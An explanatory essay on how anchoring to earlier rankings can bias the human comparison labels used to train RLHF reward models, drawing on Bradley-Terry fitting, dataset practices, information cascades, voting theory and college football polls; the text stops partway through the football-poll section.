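# Anchoring to earlier rankings in the human preference data behind reward models

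## How comparisons become a reward model, and where an earlier ranking can enter

A language model trained only to continue text from the internet writes fluently, but many of its answers are useless or harmful, and nobody can write a formula for a good answer. Chatbot developers therefore pay people to compare answers. They fit a second model, the reward model, to these comparisons so that it can score any output, and then train the language model further to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

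An annotator reads a prompt and two outputs, usually side by side, and records which is better. If the annotator has already scored the two outputs, or knows how somebody else ranked them, the choice may partly reflect that earlier ranking.

### From choices to scores

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes how the chip maker NVIDIA collected one set of comparisons. Annotators could call either output slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both outputs as too bad to compare. Three to five people labelled each pair independently. The researchers kept the three most similar labels and averaged them, dropping the pair if those three still differed widely or averaged to zero. About 7,100 pairs remained, each with a winner and a loser.

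The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model from 1952, turns winners and losers into scores. It assigns each output a number r, and the probability that people prefer output A to output B depends on the two numbers alone:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

The log-odds that A beats B equal A's score minus B's. If 75 of 100 people choose A over B, the odds are 3 to 1. The natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10, so A's score should be about 1.10 higher than B's. Only the difference between the scores affects the predictions, so scores of 1.10 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 6.10 and 5.

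Training finds the gap by reducing a penalty. For each comparison the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the current scores gave to the choice the annotator actually made. In the 75-to-25 case it works out like this:

| Score gap (A minus B) | Predicted share choosing A | Average penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| 1.10 | 75% | 0.562 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.799 |

A gap of 3 fits the 75 people who chose A very well and pays heavily for the 25 who didn't.

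A reward model is a large language model with a last layer that outputs a single number. It is fitted to thousands of pairs at once, most of them with only a few labels, so it has to learn what winning outputs have in common across prompts. This lets it score outputs that no person has read, but it also means that a consistent bias in the labels can spread. If an earlier ranking favoured long answers and influenced the annotators, the reward model can learn to reward length across all prompts. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that if annotators' working conditions shift what they reward, the reward model can absorb that shift even when the annotators work independently.

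### What a label should depend on

The fit rests on an assumption that most users of the method never state. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, do state it. Write x for the prompt, y₁ and y₂ for the two outputs, and Z for the label, with Z = 1 if the annotator prefers y₁. Then the assumption is that

$$P(Z = 1) = P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

The right-hand side contains a prompt and two outputs, but no term for the annotator's previous task, a colleague's judgment or a number shown on the screen.

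Liu and colleagues go on to relax the assumption, but in a different direction. In their model an annotator either treats a pair with care or flips a coin. Coin flips and a pull towards an earlier ranking do quite different damage, which a small calculation brings out. Let p be the share of people who would prefer A on a fresh reading, and let λ, the anchoring weight, be the share of the judgment that comes from the earlier ranking. In the simplest version the share who now choose A is

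$$p' = (1 - \lambda)\,p + \lambda a$$

where a is 1 if the earlier ranking put A first and 0 if it put B first. Take p = 0.6, which gives A a lead of 0.41 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If one judgment in five is a coin flip, 58% choose A and the lead shrinks to 0.32. If instead λ = 0.2 and the earlier ranking favoured B, only 48% choose A, and B now leads by 0.08. Carelessness blurs the order of the two outputs. A common earlier ranking can reverse it. (Real judgments need not mix in this tidy linear way, so the numbers are only an illustration.)

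Reversals of this kind require pairs on which people's own preferences are weak, and such pairs seem to be common. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small retest. Participants saw two responses to one of their own past questions and chose between them on a five-point scale. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The figure was 74% where the first judgment had been "much better" and 59% where it had been "slightly better". The sample is very small, and the pairs were unusual because a language model had preselected them for large differences in how the responses used personal information. Still, a person who can't reproduce a slight preference after three days probably doesn't hold it very firmly. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many annotation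 responses represent no genuine preference, in which case an earlier ranking could easily influence them.

### Anchoring, and effects that resemble it

The classic demonstration of anchoring involved numerical estimates, not rankings. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants, which stopped at either 10 or 65. They then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and what the percentage was. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among people who had seen 65.

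A difference of 55 points on the wheel moved the estimate by 20 points, so on the linear reading above λ was about 20/55, or 0.36. The same arithmetic implies that participants would have answered about 34% without the wheel. The wheel carried no information about the United Nations, so it should not have affected the estimates at all.

Earlier rankings of AI outputs usually carry some information, which makes anchoring hard to isolate in annotation. Anchoring is only the part of an earlier ranking's influence that goes beyond what this information justifies. Suppose an annotator's own reading makes A the better output with 60% probability, and the annotator then learns that a colleague, who is right 70% of the time and read the outputs separately, chose B. The odds for A fall from 1.5 to about 0.64, or a probability of 39%. Switching to B is now sensible for someone who needs the right answer,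 but it is still a problem for training data, because the second label partly repeats the first and the Bradley-Terry fit counts both as separate evidence about the outputs. The reward model's assumption that labels are independent can therefore fail even when every annotator reasons perfectly.

Confirmation bias affects how people handle evidence. Someone who already thinks A is better looks for A's strengths and excuses its faults. An anchor may trigger this, but people in the wheel experiment were anchored without having a belief to defend. Anchoring and confirmation bias are often grouped together. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of human feedback for text generation, puts them under one heading. Its main example involves no earlier score, only an annotator who sees a text in isolation, fails to think of better alternatives and rates it too highly.

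Herding means following other people's judgments, whether to learn from them or to fit in, so a number from a wheel or one's own previous score cannot cause it. Position bias is a preference for an output because of where or when it appears, such as on the right-hand side. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists the related primacy and recency effects, in which what comes first or last gets extra weight, among the biases that could influence annotators. Position, primacy and recency effects can all occur without an earlier judgment. In a sequence effect, the items or labels that an annotator has just handled affect the next judgment, as when a mediocre answer looks good after five terrible ones.

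*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) names anchoring among the biases that can shape expressed preferences. Whether anchoring can occur in a given dataset depends on what the annotators saw.

### What annotators see before they choose

In several recent datasets, annotators compared outputs after producing an earlier ranking of their own. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they scored each output from 1 to 5 on helpfulness and four other qualities before comparing the two. The final preferences correlate closely with the gap in helpfulness scores (0.90). Anchoring could explain this, but it could equally be that annotators honestly measured the same quality twice, and there is no comparison group because every annotator scored first. Wang and colleagues also found that when two outputs had the same helpfulness score, the labels still consistently favoured one of them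 in 45.5% of cases. This suggests that the scores did not fully determine the preferences, though the figure overstates this because some agreement would occur by chance. Annotators could not declare a tie, so three random labels would all favour the same output a quarter of the time, and choosing the three most similar labels out of four or five makes agreement more likely. The account of the data collection does not specify whether the scores stayed on the screen during the comparison, or whether annotators could go back and change them.

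*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which describes the successor dataset, includes detailed annotation guidelines. Annotators rate each response on five axes and then rank the two, and the ranking should agree with the helpfulness scores. "Slightly better" goes with a difference of at most one point, "better" with one or two, and "much better" with two or more. Annotators also write 50 to 250 words justifying each helpfulness score. A close match between scores and preferences in these data would therefore be evidence that annotators followed instructions, and could not show whether anchoring occurred. The guidelines prescribe even the opening words of each justification, but they too omit whether the scores remain visible during the ranking.

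The strength of a preference can matter as much as its direction. The HelpSteer2 experiments tested a version of the Bradley-Terry penalty that multiplies each comparison by its strength, so that "much better" counts three times as much as "slightly better". Starting from the same base model, the reward model trained with this version scored 92.7 on a standard test, compared with 91.5 for the ordinary version. With a penalty like that, an early score could affect how much the reward model learns from a pair even if it never changes the winner.

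Two other projects also put scoring first. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), on the search assistant of the Chinese platform RedNote, describes an interface in which annotators check each response for factual grounding, safety and format, and then compare the responses side by side. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025) present *InterMT*, a dataset of conversations that mix text and images. Their annotators score and compare individual turns, then use those annotations to score and rank the complete conversations. The researchers interpret the correlations between turn-level and conversation-level scores as findings about how people judge, but part of these correlations may come from the order in which the annotators worked.

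### Choices that stay in the conversation

Annotators can also see their own earlier choices when they talk to the model themselves. To collect Anthropic's early dialogue data, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a model, choose between two replies at each turn, and continue from the one they chose. By the fourth turn, the conversation includes three replies the annotator has already preferred.

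This is formally valid, because the conversation so far is part of the prompt x, and a reply that fits what came before is better in context. Anchoring would be the extra favour, beyond this fit, that an annotator shows to a reply resembling one *they* picked. Measuring it would require comparing these annotators with a second group who read the same conversation but didn't make the earlier choices.

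HelpSteer3-Preference avoids the issue. Wang and colleagues had language models write the intermediate assistant turns and asked annotators for a preference on the final turn only. Annotators must mark down a response that contradicts earlier turns, but they did not choose or rank those turns. InterMT is an intermediate case. Its conversations existed before annotation began, but its annotators had already scored the earlier turns when they judged the later ones.

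### Other people's labels

During quality control, one person often sees another's label. For InterMT, a full-time team annotated everything, a professional unit then reviewed the results, and the researchers audited 20% themselves. The reviewers presumably saw the labels they were checking. Annotations with low consistency went back for another round, but it is unclear from the description of these stages whether the person redoing the work could see the rejected label or the reviewer's opinion of it.

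*Cheems* (2025), a project on Chinese-language reward models, used a stricter procedure for its benchmark. Two annotators labelled each prompt's responses without seeing each other's answers, and had to reach 90% agreement. Where they differed, they discussed the case until they reached a consensus. Only the first labels are therefore independent. Discussion may well correct mistakes, but it may also let the more confident annotator win. Distinguishing these effects would require the labels from both before and after discussion.

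### Verdicts from a machine, and the names of models

People who build datasets now use language models at many stages, and annotators can end up seeing the models' judgments. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a language model labelled preference pairs with attributes such as the task category and how objective the question was. People then checked 500 items by answering yes or no to whether the label was correct. They accepted 96.2% of the category labels and 87.4% of the objectivity labels. Testing for anchoring would require knowing how many of the same labels they would have chosen from a blank form, which is unknown. Because these labels describe the pair and do not rank the outputs, the example shows how a model's judgment can reach annotators but does not show any effect on their preferences.

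The RedNote interface bears more directly on the comparison. Beside the query and the candidate responses, annotators see an analysis of what the user wanted, written by the policy model (the language model being trained). The stated purpose is to keep judgments "grounded in accurate information rather than annotator intuition". The analysis isn't a ranking either, but it can favour one response. If the model has misread the query and a response follows the same misreading, the analysis will make that response look right.

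Other teams keep model judgments away from annotators. Wang and colleagues prohibited language-model tools for HelpSteer3-Preference, and their vendors took measures to enforce the ban. In the memory study, a language model ranked 100 candidate pairs for each participant and selected the top 15, but the display the researchers describe showed only the query and the two responses. A hidden ranking like this determines which pairs people judge, so it can make the sample unrepresentative without anchoring anyone.

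An earlier ranking can also enter through the name of the model behind an output. An annotator who knows that one answer comes from the model at the top of a public leaderboard has that ranking in mind before reading the answer. Recent dataset papers offer no clear example of a team that showed annotators the names. Both HelpSteer datasets call the outputs Response 1 and Response 2, and the memory study calls them A and B. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that three annotators compared 150 anonymised pairs in random order, without being told which response came from the newly trained model. Websites where visitors vote between anonymous models take the same precaution. Hiding the names may not make the models fully anonymous, since someone who reads outputs all day can learn to recognise a model by its style. If the comparison involves only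 two models, correctly guessing one also identifies the other.

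## Theory: what combining many judgments can and cannot repair

Dataset builders usually guard against a careless or eccentric annotator by asking several people about the same pair and combining their answers. This works well when annotators make different mistakes. Annotators who have all seen the same earlier ranking tend to make the same mistakes, and collecting more labels can then make the result worse.

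### Borda, plurality and the Bradley-Terry fit

Two voting rules help explain what a reward model does with conflicting labels. Under the Borda count, each voter gives an item one point for every item they rank below it, and the item with the most points wins. (The weekly press poll of American college football teams is a form of Borda count.) Under plurality, the item that the most voters rank first wins.

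*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which the Borda count and plurality produce different winners. Five people rank three colours. Two of them rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Under the Borda count, a colour gets two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for third, so red wins with 7 points to blue's 6 and green's 2. Under plurality, blue wins because three of the five people put it first.

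Fitting a Bradley-Terry model ranks outputs in the same order as the Borda count. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proved this for preference data in which annotators differ in ways the model cannot observe, and Halpern, Micha and colleagues give a short proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026). They define an output's Borda score as the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random competitor. At the best fit, each output's predicted win rate must equal its actual win rate, because otherwise a small change to its Bradley-Terry score would improve the fit. An output that wins more often therefore gets a higher Bradley-Terry score. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a freely adjustable score for every output, which no real reward model has.

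Many teams reduce the labels on each pair to the majority choice before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule. The fitted model then ranks outputs by how many majority contests they win, which is called the Copeland rule. In the colour example, blue beats both red and green by three votes to two, so it would come first.

With two outputs, all of these rules pick the majority's favourite. With three or more, the rules differ in how much of each person's ranking they use, and an anchor can distort the lower places as well as the top one.

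### Why shared errors survive averaging

In 1906, about 800 people at a country fair in Plymouth guessed the weight of an ox. Their median guess was 1,207 pounds and the ox weighed 1,198, as Boston University's *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Prediction Markets* recounts. Some people guessed too high and others too low, so their errors largely offset each other. If a sign beside the ox had read "1,400 pounds", many guesses would presumably have been higher, and adding guesses from another 800 people who had read the same sign would not have corrected the median.

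The variance of an average shows how much this matters. Suppose n raters each make an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ. The variance of their average error is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar e) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\rho\bigr]$$

Independent raters have ρ = 0, so the bracket equals 1 and the variance falls in proportion to n. Otherwise each rater's error overlaps with those of the n − 1 others, and the bracket grows with the panel. A panel of m independent raters would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of raters:

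$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

Five raters at ρ = 0.3 are equivalent to about 2.3 independent raters, and ten are equivalent to about 2.7. Adding more raters can never raise this number above 1/ρ, or about 3.3.

Several groups have recently applied this formula to panels of language-model judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave ten judges preference pairs with known answers and found an average error correlation of 0.21, which makes the ten equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three stronger judges from different companies were right more than 90% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models classify whether one sentence follows from another and found them equivalent to 2.2 independent judges.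 Adding more judges with the same average correlation could raise that figure to at most about 2.6.

For human annotators, Kohli estimated 4.0 to 5.8 by drawing ten labels per item from a pool of 100. This estimate is rough because it treats the annotators as interchangeable. None of these people or models had seen an earlier ranking, so their errors were correlated for other reasons, such as items that mislead nearly everyone. Anchoring to a common ranking would add to this correlation.

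Ignoring the correlation makes evidence look stronger than it is. Hossain and colleagues drew repeated samples of 100 pairs from one part of their test and checked whether the ten judges significantly favoured the better responses. The result was significant in 79% of the samples when all 1,000 votes were counted separately, but in only 52% when each pair was treated as one observation. A Bradley-Terry fit that treats five labels on a pair as five independent observations is overconfident for the same reason.

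The effective number describes how precise an average is, and Hossain and colleagues stress that it does not predict how often a majority will be right. A theorem in *Odds Law* (2026) fills in the missing part. Let S stand for everything the voters share, and p(S) for the probability that one voter is right under those circumstances. As the number of voters grows,

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \rightarrow P\bigl(p(S) < \tfrac{1}{2}\bigr)$$

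If shared circumstances add noise but always leave the average voter more likely to be right than wrong, a majority vote still finds the answer, but needs more voters to do so. The majority remains wrong in cases where those circumstances push the average voter's chance of being right below one half.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a formula for the case where both the shared and the individual influences follow a bell curve. If each annotator is right 60% of the time and their underlying impressions have a correlation of 0.3, the majority vote of infinitely many annotators is still wrong about 32% of the time, a small improvement on the 40% error rate of a single annotator.

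### A simple model of anchoring

Whether an earlier ranking pushes annotators below one half on a given pair depends on how large the true gap is, how strongly the earlier ranking disagrees with it, and how much weight people give to the ranking. Write d for the true gap between outputs A and B, meaning the Bradley-Terry gap that people would produce on a fresh reading. Write g for the gap in the earlier ranking. With an anchoring weight of λ, the log-odds that an annotator chooses A are

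$$\log\frac{P(A \succ B)}{P(B \succ A)} = (1-\lambda)\,d + \lambda g$$

This too is only an illustration. It blends log-odds, where the simplest version of λ blends probabilities, because log-odds are what Bradley-Terry scores measure.

Suppose a share p′ of these annotators choose A. The average penalty for a fitted gap s is then

$$-p' \log \sigma(s) - (1-p') \log\bigl(1-\sigma(s)\bigr), \qquad \sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

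Its slope, σ(s) − p′, is zero when the predicted share equals p′, so the fitted gap is (1 − λ)d + λg. As the number of labels grows, the estimate approaches this blend rather than d.

The same holds for any number of outputs. Giving each output the score (1 − λ)r + λg, where r is its true score and g is its earlier score, reproduces every anchored comparison exactly. I think this is the most worrying property of the model, because the anchored labels satisfy the Bradley-Terry assumption perfectly, so no check of how well the scores fit the data could reveal the anchoring.

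Take a pair where A is truly better by 0.4, the earlier ranking put B ahead by 1.0, and λ = 0.4. The blended gap is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 1.0 = −0.16. One annotator's chance of choosing A falls from 60% to 46%, and a majority vote moves further in whichever direction the individuals lean:

| Annotators voting | Majority picks A, no anchor | Majority picks A, anchored |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 46% |
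| 5 | 68% | 43% |
| 25 | 84% | 34% |
| 101 | 98% | 21% |

The anchored annotators vote independently of one another after seeing the ranking. Their errors are correlated only because the ranking shifts everyone who judges this pair in the same direction.

The order reverses when λ exceeds d/(d + |g|), which here is 0.4/1.4, or about 0.29. A smaller weight narrows A's lead but leaves A ahead. At λ = 0.2, for example, the gap is 0.12 and 53% of annotators choose A, so extra annotators still help, though slowly. If A's true lead were 2.0, the same earlier ranking would reverse the order only at a weight above 0.67.

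Agreement between annotators does not protect against anchoring either. Two annotators in this example agree 52% of the time on a fresh reading. If the earlier ranking had put B ahead by 3.0, they would agree 60% of the time, mostly on the wrong output. A team that discards pairs with low agreement would tend to keep this pair.

More sophisticated ways of combining votes have the same problem. Kohli tried a standard method that infers each judge's error rates from patterns of agreement, and another that weights judges by their measured accuracy. Across four datasets, these closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would have achieved. On one dataset, the agreement-based method did slightly worse than a plain majority vote. Anchoring would be a particular problem for that method, because an annotator who resists the anchor disagrees with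 most colleagues and would look unreliable.

### What happens over repeated rounds

In a repeated poll, each new ranking becomes the earlier ranking for the next one. If quality stays constant and each round has enough voters to average out their individual noise, the gap after round t is

$$q_t = (1-\lambda)\,d + \lambda q_{t-1}$$

Subtracting d from both sides shows that each round multiplies the remaining error by λ, so after t rounds the error is λᵗ times its original size. If voters instead keep seeing the original ranking, every round produces the same blend. The worked case, with A truly ahead by 0.4, develops like this:

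| Round | Gap if the latest ranking is the anchor | Gap if the original ranking stays the anchor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 1 | −0.16 | −0.16 |
| 2 | 0.18 | −0.16 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.16 |
| 4 | 0.36 | −0.16 |

With the updated anchor, A takes the lead in the second round. At λ = 0.8 this would take six rounds.

Quality rarely stays constant in practice. If A's true lead grows by the same amount each round, the ranking never catches up and settles λ/(1 − λ) rounds behind. This delay is the model's form of holdover bias, and it lasts two-thirds of a round at λ = 0.4 and four rounds at λ = 0.8.

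Preference labelling is usually closer to the frozen case. People judge a pair once, perhaps with a ranking on the screen that a model computed beforehand, and their labels go into the training set. For errors to correct themselves, annotators would have to judge the same outputs again with the updated ranking in view. A developer might use a reward model trained on anchored labels to rank the next batch for annotators, but that batch contains different outputs. Only a general tendency then carries over, such as a preference for long answers, and the recursion describes this only loosely.

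### When everyone uses the earlier ranking sensibly

So far λ has stood for a bias. But sensible use of an earlier judgment, as with the colleague who is right 70% of the time, also makes labels overlap, and this can make their average less accurate.

Suppose five people estimate the quality of an output as a number. All of them have seen the same earlier score, and each forms a separate impression from reading the output. The earlier score and the five impressions have independent errors of variance 1. A rational person gives the earlier score and their own impression a weight of 1/2 each, because this cuts the variance of their error from 1 to 0.5.

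Averaging the five estimates, however, still gives the earlier score a weight of 1/2 and each impression a weight of only 1/10. All six pieces of information were equally good, so each should have had a weight of 1/6.

| How the five estimates are combined | Weight on the earlier score | Error variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of five people who used the earlier score | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| Average of five people who never saw it | 0 | 0.20 |
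| Best combination of all six pieces | 1/6 | 0.17 |

Five annotators who never saw the score produce a better average than five who used it rationally. With three annotators the two methods tie, and the advantage of hiding the score grows with each one added. As annotators are added, the variance of the average approaches zero if none of them saw the score, but it never falls below 0.25 if they all use it. Whoever combines the estimates can still add the score once at the end, so hiding it from annotators doesn't waste it.

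Forecasting researchers have studied this double counting for decades. Kim, Lim and Shaw (2001), in *The Inefficiency of the Mean Analyst Forecast as a Summary Forecast*, showed that the average of analysts' earnings forecasts gives too much weight to what all the analysts know. They recommend adding to this average a positive multiple of its latest change. Palley and Satopää (2023), in *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, describe the same overemphasis in simple averages of estimates.

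Reweighting the people does not solve the problem in the five-person example, because any set of weights that adds up to 1 leaves the earlier score with a weight of 1/2. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains the general difficulty, which is that a weight on someone's forecast applies to both the shared and the private information in it.

Separating the two takes an extra question. *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* proposes asking people for both their own estimate and their guess at the average of everyone else's. In the example, a rational person gives the earlier score a weight of 1/2 in their own estimate and 3/4 in their guess about the others. The difference between the two answers can be used to work out the shared part and weight it correctly.

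These calculations assume that the quantity being judged has one correct value. Some preference comparisons meet this assumption, for instance when one answer contains a factual error. Where tastes differ, a colleague's ranking is weaker evidence of what the current annotator prefers, so it deserves less weight.

### Judging one after another

The damage can be greater when people judge in sequence and see only what their predecessors chose. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) illustrates this with 100 people choosing between two restaurants, A and B. Everyone knows that A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each person also has a private tip. All the tips are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of them favour B, but the one person whose tip favours A chooses first.

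The first person goes to A. The second can infer that the first had a tip for A, which cancels the second person's own tip for B and leaves only the 51% in favour of A, so the second also goes to A. Since the second person would have gone to A with either tip, the third learns nothing from that choice and is in the same position. All 100 people end up at A. If the second person had followed the tip for B, the third and everyone after would have gone to B.

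*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes informational cascades, in which people's choices no longer depend on their own information. Its basic model applies easily to annotation. One of two outputs is better, with even odds at the start, and each annotator's own reading is right with probability p. The first annotator follows their own reading. If the second annotator's reading conflicts with the first choice, the evidence is balanced and the second annotator tosses a coin. If the first two annotators make the same choice, the third should join them regardless of their own reading, and so should everyone later. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel and the process starts again.

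Cascades start quickly. At p = 0.6, the chance that one has begun after two annotators is 76%, and after ten it is above 99.9%. The probability that the cascade settles on the better output is

$$P(\text{correct cascade}) = \frac{p(p+1)}{2(1 - p + p^2)}$$

If each annotator is right with probability p = 0.6, an endless line of annotators who see earlier choices settles on the right answer 63% of the time, barely better than a single annotator. A majority of just five annotators who judge separately does better, at 68%. At p = 0.7 the figures are 75% and 84%.

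A public ranking can reduce accuracy further, even if it is better than any one person's judgment. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) consider a public signal slightly more accurate than each private one. Everybody follows it from the start, so their choices never reveal their private information. If private signals are right 60% of the time and a public ranking is right 61% of the time, the group ends up at 61%, below the 63% it would have reached without the ranking. A sufficiently accurate ranking does help. Letting the best-informed person go first has a similar drawback. The survey mentions that, according to the Talmud, judges in the ancient Hebrew high court voted from least to most senior.

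Cascades are also fragile because they rest on very little evidence. One new public signal that is as informative as a single person's own judgment can be enough to break a cascade. A few annotators known to have judged without seeing the earlier choices could therefore undo a mistaken consensus.

The answer format also affects how much later people can learn from earlier answers. On a continuous scale, people's answers usually still shift a little with their own information, and later people can learn from those shifts. Adding only a middle option to a binary choice is less reliable. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe a case with p = 0.7 in which people can choose 0, 1/2 or 1, and large errors carry disproportionately larger penalties than small ones. The first person then chooses 1/2 whatever their private signal, so the choice reveals nothing about that signal. A "tie" button could have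 this effect on annotators who want above all to avoid a serious mistake.

Most annotation projects differ from the situation these models describe. Annotators generally work in parallel, and someone who does see an earlier label typically sees only one or two, often with a written justification that reveals more than the choice alone. Annotators may also be paid for speed or for agreeing with a reviewer, which gives them reasons to follow others that the models leave out. The closest match to the models is a review chain in which each person sees the previous verdict and can only accept or reject it.

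### Can a voting rule be immune to anchoring?

Another approach accepts that individual judgments are anchored and looks for a way of combining them that gives the same result anyway. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, asked whether such a rule exists when people approve or reject options that they see one at a time. The anchor is the best option a voter has seen so far. A voter approves a new option only if it is acceptable and better than every earlier one. Approvals can't be withdrawn later.

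Their example has five voters and two options, a and b, both acceptable to everyone. Two voters prefer a and three prefer b. If everybody sees their favourite first, they approve only that, and b wins by three approvals to two. If everybody sees a first, the two who prefer a still approve only a. The other three approve a, then see b, which they like better, and approve that as well. Now a wins by five approvals to three, although nobody's preferences have changed.

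They then prove that no approval rule avoids this unless it ignores the voters altogether and always returns the same result. The proof starts from the fact that under any other rule, some voter is sometimes pivotal, meaning that exchanging one ballot for another changes the outcome. It is always possible to choose these two ballots so that they have an option in common. (If they have none, compare each with a ballot that approves everything on either. The outcome must differ for at least one of these comparisons.)

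Suppose the pivotal voter likes the common option best and finds all the others acceptable. If this voter sees the options on the first ballot from worst to best, they will cast exactly that ballot, because each option beats the ones before it and they approve nothing shown after their favourite. If they instead see the options on the second ballot from worst to best, they will cast the second ballot, so the order of presentation alone changes the outcome.

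This worst-case result requires an order tailored to the pivotal voter's preferences. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou also show that, under standard approval voting, an organiser who knows nothing about the voters cannot exploit the order without risking a worse result than another order would have given. Someone designing an annotation interface usually knows little about each annotator's preferences on each pair, but can still bias the labels by accident.

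In *Anchor-proofness in Voting with Ranked Ballots* (2026), Fioravanti and Terzopoulou keep the same anchoring process but let voters rank the options they have retained. They prove that a rule is immune to presentation order if and only if it uses first choices alone, so immunity requires discarding the rest of each ranking.

A voter's favourite beats everything seen before it, so it always gets onto the ballot and always comes first. A rule that uses only first choices therefore gives the same result whatever order voters see the options in. Conversely, a rule that is immune to viewing order cannot depend on anything below first place. Any two sets of ballots with the same first choices could have come from voters who saw their acceptable options from worst to best. Had those voters seen their favourites first, each ballot would have listed only the favourite, and the two sets would have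 been identical. An immune rule must give each original set the same result as its shortened version, so it must give both original sets the same result.

Plurality passes this test and the Borda count fails it. Suppose the five people ranking colours find all three acceptable, a first place earns two points, and colours missing from a ballot earn none. If everyone sees the colours from worst to best, the ballots are complete and red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. If everyone sees their favourite first, each ballot lists only one colour and blue wins the Borda count by 6 to 4. Blue wins under plurality in both cases.

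These theorems do not show that reward models need plurality. In them, the anchor is an option seen earlier, whereas in preference labelling it may be a score, a colleague's verdict or a model's ranking. The theorems also assume that voters always recognise their favourite. Such voters would always pick the better of two outputs, so pairwise labels would be immune to anchoring. The anchoring weight λ describes a more basic failure, which plurality does not protect against, in which the earlier ranking changes the first choice itself.

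The theorems apply more directly when annotators rank several outputs in turn and the team then converts the ranking into pairs. Halpern and colleagues describe this as common practice. Four ranked outputs give six pairs, three of which involve the top output. Keeping only those three would follow the logic of the second theorem, but the reward model would get no direct comparisons between a mediocre answer and a bad one.

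## Field evidence: football polls and university reputation surveys

The recursion for repeated polls predicts that an anchored ranking lags actual quality. Testing this requires people who repeatedly rank the same things with the previous ranking in view. American sports journalists have ranked football teams this way every autumn since 1936.

### How the football poll works

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, has about 60 writers and broadcasters rank the 25 best college football teams out of more than 100. Teams play at most once a week, usually on Saturday, and AP publishes the combined ranking on Sunday afternoon (Newsday, 2025). A first-place vote earns a team 25 points and a 25th-place vote earns it one, so the poll is a Borda count in which voters rank only some of the teams. Voters submit their first ballots before the season starts and their last after it ends.

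Anyone filling out a ballot on Sunday knows Saturday's scores, last week's combined ranking and their own last ballot. AP instructs voters to judge "performance, not reputation or preseason speculation" (College Poll Archive, *AP Voting Guidelines*). It also encourages large changes. If the 16th-ranked team has just won big and the eighth-ranked team has lost 52–6 to a mediocre opponent, a voter may put No. 16 above No. 8. Stone and Zafar (2010) report in *Bayesian Social Learning, Conformity, and Stubbornness* that AP added the warning about preseason speculation in 2008. An AP official told them that the warning was meant to make voters respond to results and that it did not change the policy.

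The instructions leave "best" undefined. In The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AP Top 25 ballot review* (2026), a voter asks whether preseason ballots should reflect how good teams are now or where they will finish, and answers "both". *How AP Top 25 voters ranked the latest poll with Alabama's loss* (Olson, 2024) quotes a voter with 46 years' experience who found it hard to decide how much to "penalize" teams, which presumably means moving them down from last week's rank.

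### When a stable ranking is justified

Even a perfect voter would keep much of last week's ballot, so a team that ranks third in September and fourth in October may owe its October rank to anchoring, or it may still be good.

A small calculation shows how much. Suppose the preseason opinion of a team's strength has an error variance of 1, and a single game measures that strength with an error variance of 4. The best estimate weights each source by the inverse of its variance. After one game, the preseason opinion should still have a weight of 1/(1 + 1/4), or 0.80. Later in the season the weights look like this:

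| Games played | Justified weight on the preseason opinion | Justified weight on last week's estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 0.25 | 0.94 |

The preseason opinion should fade, while last week's estimate deserves increasing weight because it reflects all the earlier games. Holdover bias is only the weight a voter gives an earlier opinion beyond the weight it deserves. A voter who gives last week's estimate a weight of 0.94 shows no bias after twelve games, but considerable bias after the first.

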